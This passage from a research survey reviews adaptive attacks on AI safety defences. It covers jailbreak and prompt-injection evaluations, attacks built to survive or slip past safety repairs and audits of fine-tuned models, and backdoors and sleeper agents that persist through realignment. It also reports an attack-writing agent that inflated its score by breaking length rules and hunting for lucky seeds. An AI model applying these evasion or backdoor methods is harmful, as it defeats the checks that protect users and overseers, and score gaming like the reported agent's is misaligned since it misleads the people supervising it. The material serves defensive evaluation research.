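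Some of these defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as an image-cleaning filter whose output changes in abrupt jumps. Others ran so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew too large to use. Athalye and colleagues got around these obstacles by substituting a smoother calculation when working out how to change the image, then testing the changed image on the real defence.

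Randomised defences needed a different answer. Suppose a defence applies a random transformation t, such as a resizing, before it classifies each image. The gradient for one draw of t is a poor guide to the next draw, so an ordinary attack wanders. The attacker can instead aim at the average over all the draws, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇f(t_i(x))

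where t_1 to t_n are sample draws that the attacker makes at home. Imagine a defence with 1,000 possible transformations and an altered image that would fool the model under 950 of them. An attacker who tunes the image to a single draw may find something that works for that draw and few others. Averaging over a few dozen draws favours changes that work for most of them. If the attacker finds the image that works for 950, the attack succeeds 95% of the time without any need to predict what the defence will choose.

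Carlini and colleagues add that a vast number of possible random draws may protect a model no better than a modest number, since an input that works across a moderate sample often works on the rest. Randomness protects a model only to the extent that different draws require different attacks. This is relevant to the private choices a defender makes when using a public repair.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other. Four of the seven classified no images correctly under attack. The two defences that didn't depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. The better known of the two generates fresh examples throughout training, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with its designers' claims.

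Athalye and colleagues also point out an asymmetry. An attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

### Checking the attack as well as the defence

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad, and Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for telling which. It starts with a threat model, because without one there is no claim about the defence that an experiment could refute. The test must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they consider tests against fixed attacks "of very limited utility".

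Much of the checklist consists of simple comparisons whose result a sound attack should make predictable.

| Test | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | Success stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Allow larger changes to the input | Success rises | The attack has a flaw |
| Remove the limit on changes | Success reaches 100% | The attack has a flaw |
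| Compare an attack that uses gradients with one that sees only outputs | The gradient attack does better | The defence is hiding its gradients |
| Fix a defence's random choices | The attack succeeds | Something other than randomness is stopping the attack |
| Try a new attack on a model known to be weak | The attack succeeds | The attack may never work on anything |
| Compare the adaptive attack with standard ones | The adaptive attack does better | The attacker has adapted badly |

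The first row matters most for judging how hard a researcher has tried to break a defence. Gradient-based attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps on standard image tasks, but one defence required a million. Attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so stopping at 100 mostly makes the defence look stronger than it is. The equivalent test for a repaired language model is to retrain it with more and more steps and data until the attack stops improving.

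Researchers should also count an input as safe only if it survives every attack, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each succeed on half of the inputs, the defence may protect the other half or nothing, depending on whether the attacks succeed on the same inputs. If a repair paper reports only a separate average for each attack, readers may not see that almost every harmful request succeeds under at least one of them.

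Passing all these tests does little to show that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass them all, and that some of the strongest known defences fail some of them.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

The advice changed what researchers did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, and each performed substantially worse than its designers had claimed, even though almost all of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive test.

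These tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how the new defence differed. Others pursued the wrong goal. An attack searches for inputs with a high loss, but in several papers a high loss didn't reliably mean that the model was wrong, so even a perfect search could have failed. Many of the attacks were also too complicated. The successful attacks were consistently simpler, sometimes because they targeted only the one or two components on which an elaborate defence depended.

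One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and deliberately makes the gradient useless. Croce and colleagues later ran their standard collection of four attacks on it and measured a robust accuracy of 18.5%. The only one of the four that doesn't use gradients had done much better than the others, a warning sign in the checklist. When they restarted that attack from 30 random points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. They excluded randomised defences and some other designs from their public ranking because no standard attack tested them reliably.

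Tramèr and colleagues' findings also make the one near-adaptive test of one-example realignment less convincing. That test tried a single reasonable guess at a weakness, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had also tested reasonable guesses.

### Twelve language model defences

Research on language models then repeated much of this history, mostly with two kinds of text attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get around the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task.

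Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate filter to spot malicious text, and two rely on a secret check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model proposes and revises attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. None of these types was new in principle. The researchers chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence. For the reinforcement learning attacks, they gave the attacking model the method section of the paper that described the defence.

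The original evaluations of most of the twelve defences found attack success rates near zero, but later attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, and the search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, failed on every request. Data Sentinel, one of the two defences with a secret check, had a reported miss rate near zero, including against some adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

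They also ran seven of the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a benchmark where the model handles simulated office and travel tasks. The table compares the benchmark's own fixed attack with the evolutionary search. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the model completed.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
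| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both appeared to block the fixed attack completely. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other defences, but it reduced the model's utility by nearly half.

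A fixed attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, although the search succeeded 75% of the time. Even a useless defence would therefore have received a perfect score against the fixed attack on that model. Repairs can likewise seem more effective than they are when researchers test them on models that have lost little of their safety.

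Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. On Llama 3.3, a fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time, a search with no knowledge of MELON reached 76%, and a search with full knowledge of the paper and code reached 95%. In this test, the attacker's effort raised the success rate more than knowledge of the defence did. This is one defence on one model, but it suggests that "adaptive" covers both how hard the attacker tries and how much the attacker knows, and that researchers should measure the two separately.

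The human results support the same conclusion. The participants weren't told that a defence might be present. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

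Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text can't change the plan and most of the attacks would have failed by design. Those defences suit fewer tasks and lose some utility, but without testing them the study can't show that every kind of defence is hopeless. None of the twelve defences in the study repaired a fine-tuned model, either. The attackers could change only what the model reads, whereas the publisher of a fine-tuned model can set every weight before a repair begins. That extra freedom is a reason to expect repairs to do no better, but it isn't evidence that they fail.

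### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive testing used to require scarce experts and a lot of their time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Their program searched combinations of known attack components, and they ran it on 24 defences of image classifiers. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool. For the rest, it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues still thought that no automatic method could invent truly new attacks.

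Language model agents can do more of the work of breaking a defence, because they can read a paper and its code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 75 implementations of image defences to break, 24 from tidy teaching exercises and 51 from real research code. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Agents improved quickly on the real defences, from 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30% with the later Claude Opus 4, although the two models scored almost the same on the exercises. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so 37% is best treated as a minimum for what agents can now break.

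Coding assistants have also attacked language model defences. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, assistants such as Claude Code read the code of the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that automatically generated injections restored a meaningful success rate against most defences that had stopped a fixed attack. In a few cases, mainly against defences that were already weak, they did worse than the fixed attack.

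*Claudini* (2026) had agents write new attack algorithms. The agents started with 33 published methods and a program that scored each new attempt, then revised their work over about a hundred rounds. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of dangerous requests it had not seen before, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against the larger version of Meta SecAlign, new algorithms reached 100%, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning.

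The agents had developed their algorithms on unrelated models and for a different task, so by the usual definition their attack on Meta SecAlign was fixed, but it still succeeded every time. They had mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and they did far worse without the library of earlier methods. They also needed supervision. Late in one run, an agent began to inflate its score by breaking the rules on attack length and searching for random seeds that happened to score well, which brought no benefit on new requests.

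*Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum standard for any new defence. The case for this is mostly that automation saves labour. When Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide. Agents can now take over the work of reading and repairing unfamiliar code, although old research code remains an obstacle. When Carlini and colleagues assembled *AutoAdvExBench*, most of the published defences they tried still wouldn't run after several hours of effort.

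None of these agents attacked a safety repair. Each attempt would take more work than testing a text prompt, because the agent would have to train a model, apply the repair, and measure both refusal and utility. But many repairs take only seconds or minutes to apply, and libraries such as SafeTune already collect working implementations. A research group with the resources to develop a repair could probably also run agents against it for a few days, and so could a motivated attacker.

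### What an adaptive test can and cannot establish

A successful attack shows that a defence fails under the threat model tested, but a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. For example, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which writes a policy to control an agent's use of tools and updates it as the agent works. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a handwritten adaptive attack only 2.6%.

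The low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as Progent's strength, as the paper warns. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one fails the last test in the table of checks above. The paper tested one attack, without access to the model's internals, on one weak model. The defence also cut the agent's utility on office tasks from 56.3% to 28.5% and needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model.

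The number of attempts also affects the result. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), built 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads the defender's replies and changes its approach between rounds. The attacker succeeded on its first turn 0–1% of the time, so every defender would have looked almost perfect in a single-turn test.

No list of failed attacks is ever complete, so Nasr and colleagues argue that the most researchers can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. How much confidence that failure justifies depends on who tried, what they knew, how long they spent and whether their attack worked on anything else. Papers that report only the attack's final success rate leave out most of what readers need to judge the result.

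A test can make the attacker too strong as well as too weak. If an attacker may change an image without limit, they can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier's new answer will be correct. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist that a defence be judged under the threat model its designers stated. An attack outside those limits may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim.

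An attacker's computing power is hard to limit fairly. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty, arguing that a defence isn't secure in the way encryption is if a day's work on rented processors can break it. That standard is reasonable when the defender claims to stop attacks altogether. But every repair would fail it against an attacker who holds the model's weights, because someone with unlimited data and computing power could train a harmful model from scratch. A fair test against that attacker measures how well the repair holds up and how useful the model remains after the attack.

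## What an attacker gains from knowing the repair

To attack a repair, the attacker prepares a model that the defender will then repair, and the attack succeeds or fails based on the repaired model. This makes it a different problem from writing a jailbreak. Reading the repair paper helps to the extent that it lets the attacker predict how the repair will change the model.

### The attacker's problem

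Let θ be the weights that the attacker hands over and R the repair, so that R(θ) is the model people will actually use. An ordinary fine-tuning attack tries to make θ harmful. If the defender repairs every model, that is wasted effort unless the harm is still there in R(θ). The uploader and the publisher therefore want to

maximise ASR(R(θ)), subject to U(R(θ)) ≥ u and θ ∈ Θ

Here U is utility, u is the lowest utility the attacker will accept, and Θ is the set of models the attacker can produce within the attack budget. A publisher can set every weight, so Θ is very large. For an uploader, Θ contains only the models that the provider's training can produce from a dataset the provider accepts. In both cases, θ does not have to look harmful before the repair. The weight holder faces a different problem, because that attacker starts from R(θ) and trains it again.

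To measure what knowledge is worth, let θ_K be the best model an attacker can prepare knowing some set of facts K about the repair, and θ_0 the best that the same attacker can prepare without them. Then

gain(K) = ASR(R(θ_K)) − ASR(R(θ_0))

The attempts with and without knowledge of the repair must have the same budget. Otherwise the difference in their results reflects effort as well as knowledge, and the tests of MELON showed that effort can have the larger effect.

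The facts in K can cover six parts of a repair.

| Part of the repair | What knowing it allows | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Predicting what the repair will change | Every published method |
| Code | Rehearsing the attack with the usual settings | SafeTune, SLDR, HyperSafe |
| Reference model | Calculating the safety vector, or finding the layers the repair will target | RESTA, Safe LoRA, SLDR |
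| Repair data | Training against the defender's own examples | Antidote, one-example realignment |
| Thresholds | Staying just inside what the defender accepts | SafeMERGE, SLDR, HyperSafe |
| Random seed | Preparing for one outcome instead of an average | RESTA when it uses DARE |

*SLDR* repairs a model by retraining only two of its layers, and an attacker can work out which two if the defender follows the published method with a public model. To choose the layers, the defender scales each layer of the aligned model up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model then refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. One of the chosen layers strengthens refusal the most when scaled up, and the other weakens it the most. The calculation uses the aligned model as it was before fine-tuning, so anyone who has that model can repeat it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layers are 12 and 13.

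Keeping the repair data private may also hide less from an attacker than it seems to. In Huang and colleagues' Antidote, the provider uses a private set of harmful questions and answers to choose which weights to delete. But choosing the weights with harmless data worked almost as well, so an attacker could probably guess most of them without the private set. Zhang and colleagues print the single refusal they used for one-example realignment. A defender could easily pick another, but the training signal from one general refusal closely resembles the average signal from the whole safety set. This similarity is why one example is enough for the repair, and it also means that keeping the example secret would hide little.

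In HyperSafe, Aliev and colleagues build each side network from the fine-tuned model's internal states, which a publisher can shape in advance. Nobody appears to have tested whether a publisher could exploit this to make the defender build a bad side network.

### A toy example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses harmful requests when its refusal score is at least 0.5. The aligned model scores 0.8. Harmless fine-tuning lowers the score to 0.2, and a fixed repair that adds 0.6 brings it back to 0.8.

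An attacker who knows the size of the repair can calculate how far to lower the model's score. Any model that scores below −0.1 will still be under 0.5 after the repair. If the attacker trains the model down to −0.2, the repair raises it only to 0.4, and the model still complies. An attacker who didn't know about the repair might well have stopped at 0.2, since the model already complies at that score.

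The defender can respond by measuring the damage first and adding whatever it takes to bring the score back to 0.8. That repairs the model at −0.2, but the attacker can now exploit whatever the defender doesn't measure. Suppose the true score is the sum of a part the defender measures and a part the defender doesn't. If the attacker leaves the measured part at 0.8 and lowers the hidden part to −0.6, the defender sees nothing wrong and adds nothing.

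| Model | Measured part | Hidden part | True score | After fixed repair (+0.6) | After measured repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8, refuses | 0.8, refuses |
| Attack on the fixed repair | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4, complies | 0.8, refuses |
| Attack on the measured repair | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8, refuses | 0.2, complies |

Each repair stops the attack designed for the other, so the attacker most needs to know which one the defender will use. A defender could apply both, or add a very large fixed repair, but real repairs that are too strong damage the model. In SafeTune's medical case, a full-strength safety vector destroyed both refusal and medical knowledge.

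The fixed repair resembles RESTA, which adds its safety vector at a constant strength of 0.5. A real model has billions of weights instead of two numbers, so the hidden part could be in many more places.

### What happened when attackers knew the defence

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran experiments of this kind. They wrote a simple repair that belongs to the same family as Safe LoRA, in that it filters the change ΔW that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. A standard decomposition splits the change into separate directions, ranked by size:

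ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …

The repair deletes the first two terms and keeps the rest. It assumes that the largest directions carry the harm.

This assumption looked sound at first. Lee and colleagues attacked four models with 5 to 100 harmful examples, and wherever the attack had worked, the repair restored refusal to between 76% and 100%. Deleting two random directions never brought it above 26%. That comparison slightly overstates the repair's advantage, because random directions also contain less of the change.

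On Llama-3.1-8B, two changes to the attack weakened the repair, though neither was aimed at it. Letting the adapter modify more of the model's matrices reduced the refusal rate after repair from 99% of the original rate to 74%, and training for longer reduced it to 35%. An attacker who knew the repair spread the harmful change over many directions, so that the top two contained 15% of its energy instead of about 60%, and the model refused nothing after the repair.

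The share of unsafe answers after repair was 26–62% for a standard attack and 94–98% for the informed one, depending on the training run. Knowing the repair therefore raised the share by 32 to 72 percentage points. But it did not guarantee success, since a second informed attack took hold in only two of three runs, and the repair restored refusal to 72–94% in those two.

Lee and colleagues also tested a projection modelled on Safe LoRA, though they didn't use the published code. As a control, they shrank the whole fine-tuning change by a matching amount, regardless of direction. The projection beat this control against ordinary attacks, but not against either of the informed attackers. Safe LoRA assumes that a defender can use the alignment directions to decide which changes to keep, and doing so gave no advantage over the control against these attackers.

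These results come from one model and 50 harmful requests, and the main target was a repair the researchers wrote themselves. They are still the closest thing to an adaptive test of a weight repair.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tested a defence that acts during fine-tuning. They copied internal states from a clean model into an attacked one, layer by layer, and found the depth at which this restored refusal. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack. With 100 harmful examples, refusal rates stayed between 0% and 4% in all six models. In Llama, the depth at which clean states restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, so training had produced the same behaviour by a different route, as with the hidden part of the toy example.

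Lee and colleagues call the attack on the frozen model adaptive, but the attacker hardly needs to know anything, because training changes whatever is left unfrozen. They based the freeze on an earlier defence that had seemed to work mainly because its designers tested it with backdoor data and ordinary instructions instead of plainly harmful examples.

The freeze helped when there was little harmful data. In Llama, it worked with ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. When 5% of a customer's data was harmful, refusal rates stayed at 74–92%, but when 15% was harmful, they fell to 8–14%. A provider could reasonably use the freeze to protect a customer whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but an attacker can get past it by adding more.

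### Passing the diagnosis

An attacker can also avoid the repair altogether. Many defenders will first check whether a model needs repairing:

R_D(θ) = R(θ) if D(θ) ≥ τ, and θ otherwise

where D is some measure of damage and τ a threshold. An attacker who keeps D(θ) below τ gets the original weights back untouched, however good R is. Seth and colleagues designed SafeTune around this order of work. The user measures the drift, picks a repair to suit it, and releases the model only if it then passes a set of safety thresholds.

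The measurement usually depends on automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers models gave under attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining their scores didn't help, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

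This result is less damning than it sounds, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they found just 1,437 of them harmful. The sample therefore contained mostly difficult cases, and the judges' errors tended to exaggerate the attacks' success. An attacker who wants to pass a diagnosis needs judges to miss harmful answers instead. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimised text led judges to pass every harmful answer, and in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Fine-tuning gives an attacker a great deal of control over how a model phrases its answers, so judges' sensitivity to style is a serious weakness here.

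Two reasonable measures can disagree even when no one is trying to fool them. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers using a search for refusal phrases and Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The two methods gave conflicting results on 9,653 answers, mostly ones that contained no stock refusal but were labeled safe by Llama Guard.

A more thorough way to diagnose a model is to have an AI agent investigate it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. Many of the attacked models looked fairly safe on a standard benchmark and misbehaved only when the agent prompted them in the way the attack required.

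The table shows how many attacks the agent caught with different tools when the threshold allowed it to flag 1% of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

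The training data made the biggest difference, because the agent could learn from it what to look for. A fine-tuning provider has that data, but someone who downloads a publisher's model usually doesn't and can use only the tools in the first two rows.

Harmless drift makes auditing harder. Some honest customers' models had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the auditing agent noticed. To avoid rejecting these customers, a provider has to set the threshold high enough to let their models through, which can also let attackers through. Repeating the audit helps. Using only the training data and the models' answers to its questions, one agent caught 5.6% of attacks with no false alarms, while a second agent that reviewed ten separate audits caught 49.4%.

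These rates were measured on eight fixed attacks, whose designers weren't trying to beat this auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker could succeed. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so a current auditor would probably catch more. However, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that defences that examine training examples or answers one at a time can't reliably stop an attack in which every sample is harmless by itself, and a better model won't remove this limit.

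A defender can inspect the weights instead. Lee and colleagues built a detector that measures how widely a fine-tuning change spreads across directions, and they calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. To beat the repair, their informed attack produced a very unusual model, which scored 0.97, compared with at most 0.55 for the harmless ones. Varying the attack's strength roughly 300-fold never brought its score below 0.80.

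But the detector was poor at catching attacks in general. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless models, it caught 3 of 14 attacks that had defeated the repair. It would have caught the adaptive attacker, but ten of the eleven attacks it missed were ordinary ones.

Some repairs run their diagnosis again on every request. SLDR's router sends a request to the repaired layers only if the model's internal state is closer to the states produced by known harmful prompts than to those produced by harmless ones. On four standard benchmarks of harmful requests, at most 1.75% of its answers were harmful. Under an attack based on Zulu, a language with little training data, the rate was 61.5%, compared with 66.8% for the unrepaired model, even though the attack was not aimed at the router. The test doesn't separate requests that the router missed from requests that the repaired model answered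 anyway, though the SLDR paper identifies a stronger router as the next step.

A defender can repair every model and every request without checking, but this can reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. With its router switched off, SLDR's accuracy on news classification fell from 84.3% to 72.7%. A diagnosis lets a defender use a stronger repair with less harm to honest users, but the attacker can then target the diagnosis as well as the repair.

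### What repair papers test

No published study appears to have attacked RESTA, Antidote or the released Safe LoRA code using knowledge of how the repair works. The lack of such attacks is weak evidence about how strong these tools are, because the papers that introduced and compared repairs mostly covered other questions.

Several papers, including those on SafeTune and HyperSafe, studied only drift caused by harmless fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues also leave open whether repairs last through repeated fine-tuning. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tests its safety recovery after one pass over one harmless instruction dataset.

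Others used deliberate but fixed attacks. Huang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data, the number of examples, the learning rate and the length of training. They aimed for a repair that works however the fine-tuning was done, but that claim does not cover an attacker who knows how Antidote scores the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a restored model against small changes to its weights and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Prefilling succeeded 63.0% of the time on the restored model, compared with 78.4% after plain LoRA training and 47.4% on the base model. Prefilling exploits a general weakness of aligned models, so it would work much the same way for an attacker who did not know about the repair.

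The SLDR tests are among the broadest, covering four models, five tasks, two judges and training data that is up to 100% harmful. The results show that the repair is robust to more of the same attack. But the main experiments don't include an attacker who knows the two chosen layers or the router's threshold, although the paper explains how to obtain both.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this, with an attack that trained against their own repair example. After the repair, the attack's success rates were 0% for Llama, 16.4% for Mistral and 10.3% for Qwen, almost exactly the same as when the repair followed a plain harmful attack. But the repair may be fragile in other ways. When the SLDR researchers applied one-example realignment to a Llama model, harmful answers fell on their main benchmark but rose on three others, in one case from 15.8% to 22.5%. They were testing a competing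 method, so the result needs repeating.

Studies also tend to limit what the defender knows about the attack without considering what the attacker knows about the repair. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues assume that a defender who realigns an untrusted model knows neither the technique nor the data used to damage it. That is realistic, but it is just as realistic to assume that the attacker has read the literature on realignment. Li and colleagues list surviving a safety repair among the usual aims of a fine-tuning attack. In their experiments, a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

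### The minimum an adaptive test should report

Lee and colleagues end with five checks for any defence based on locating safety inside a model: tell the attacker about it, report the range in which it works, test it on harmless requests, compare it with a matched control, and give the defender something to observe. With a few additions, these would serve for repairs in general. A paper that claims a repair resists informed attackers should report at least:

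1. Which attacker it considers, who acts last, and which of the six parts of the repair the attacker knows.
2. The attack budget, including how many times the attacker could rehearse against the repair, and the result of a fixed attack with the same budget.
3. The refusal or attack success rate at every stage, over several training runs. For Lee and colleagues' repair of Llama, refusal was 92–96% originally and 0% after a standard attack. The repair brought it back to 26–66% after the standard attack and to 0% after the informed one. For a backdoor, the rates should cover requests with and without the trigger.
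4. The strength of attack at which the repair stops working. An average over weak and strong attacks hides this.
5. The repaired model's utility and its refusals of harmless requests. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried refused 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The choice of utility measure matters too. When they deleted just enough directions to restore refusal, models kept 98% of what they had gained at predicting the task's reference answers but only 28% of the improvement in the answers they wrote.
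6. A control that changes the weights by the same amount without using the repair's central idea.
7. If the defender diagnoses before repairing, how often the attack passes the diagnosis and how often honest models fail it.
8. How the researchers judged harm, with a second scoring method and human labels for a sample that includes answers the judge considered safe.

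## Harmful behaviour that outlasts or exploits later training

A publisher often can't know which repair a defender will use, or whether anyone will repair the model at all. The publisher can plant behaviour that later training is unlikely to remove, instead of preparing for one repair. Papers on this subject describe three kinds of harmful behaviour and don't always distinguish them. Some backdoors survive later training although nobody designed them to. Others survive because the attacker designed them to. Other harmful behaviour is absent from the released model and appears only when someone trains the model further.

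A short calculation shows how all of this can happen. Suppose that later training, whether a repair or ordinary fine-tuning, minimises a loss L. Let S(θ) be the strength of the hidden behaviour, for instance the average log-probability of harmful answers when the trigger is present. One small training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L, which changes the strength by roughly

S(θ − η∇L) − S(θ) ≈ −η ∇L · ∇S

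The step weakens the hidden behaviour if the dot product is positive, strengthens it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, realignment trains on harmful requests without it. This can remove a backdoor only as a side effect, through weights that handle requests both with and without the trigger. A publisher who sets every weight before release has some control over that side effect. The approximation covers a single small step, so it can't predict the result of a whole repair.

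### Backdoors from 2024 and a retest in 2026

Two papers from 2024 made the persistence of harmful behaviour a well-known problem. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Yuanpu Cao, Bochuan Cao and Jinghui Chen planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, and reported that it escaped standard safety evaluations and persisted after realignment. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, showed more broadly that undesirable behaviour tied to a particular condition can persist through later safety training. BEEAR and CROW, the repairs aimed at backdoors, were published later.

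Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, retested both repairs, realignment and pruning. They planted an ordinary backdoor and Cao, Cao and Chen's backdoor in two newer models, applied each repair separately, and measured the attack success rate on 208 harmful requests with the trigger present. For realignment, they trained the models further on 300 clean examples. For pruning, they removed 20% of the weights using Wanda, a compression method that deletes the weights that seem to matter least.

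| Repair | Ordinary backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B | Cao, Cao and Chen's, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary backdoor, Qwen3.5-9B | Cao, Cao and Chen's, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Realignment | 0.0% | 14.4% | 1.4% | 97.1% |
| BEEAR | 0.5% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 7.7% |
| CROW | 7.2% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 96.2% |
| Pruning | 74.0% | 85.6% | 21.6% | 6.2% |
| 4-bit quantization | 97.1% | 96.2% | 64.9% | 97.6% |

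Realignment removed the ordinary backdoor from both models. It removed most of Cao, Cao and Chen's backdoor from Llama but almost none of it from Qwen, so their claim of persistence held up on Qwen and largely failed on Llama. No repair worked in all four cases, although in each case at least one repair brought the backdoor below 7%. Realignment and BEEAR together might have dealt with all four, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try combining repairs.

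Some of the differences between models come from how strongly the repairs were applied. To protect Qwen's utility, Zhang and colleagues gave BEEAR and CROW a learning rate less than a hundredth of the one they used on Llama. The lower rate may explain why both repairs did worse against the ordinary backdoor on Qwen, so these results are little evidence of how well either could work there with more careful tuning.

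The results for a third model, Gemma4-12B, could be misread in another way. Neither backdoor exceeded 5.8% after any repair, but before repair the ordinary one had reached only 1.4% and Cao, Cao and Chen's only 22.0%. The attacks had mostly failed already, so the repairs had little to remove.

Zhang and colleagues tested a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* model that BEEAR's developers had built from Mistral-7B, using 88 requests about code and cybersecurity. The backdoor's success rate was 93.2% before repair and 92.0% after realignment, which agrees with the 2024 finding. CROW reduced it to 59.5%, and both BEEAR and pruning reduced it to 0.0%. BEEAR's developers had released this model alongside their repair, which gave BEEAR an advantage that pruning lacked. Pruning probably didn't succeed just by breaking the model, because a different backdoor in the same base model still worked 91.8% of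 the time after pruning.

The old result therefore still holds for realignment, but not for repairs that work in other ways. It also concerns a copy with seven billion parameters, so it can't show how the original models would have fared.

### Survival through ordinary fine-tuning

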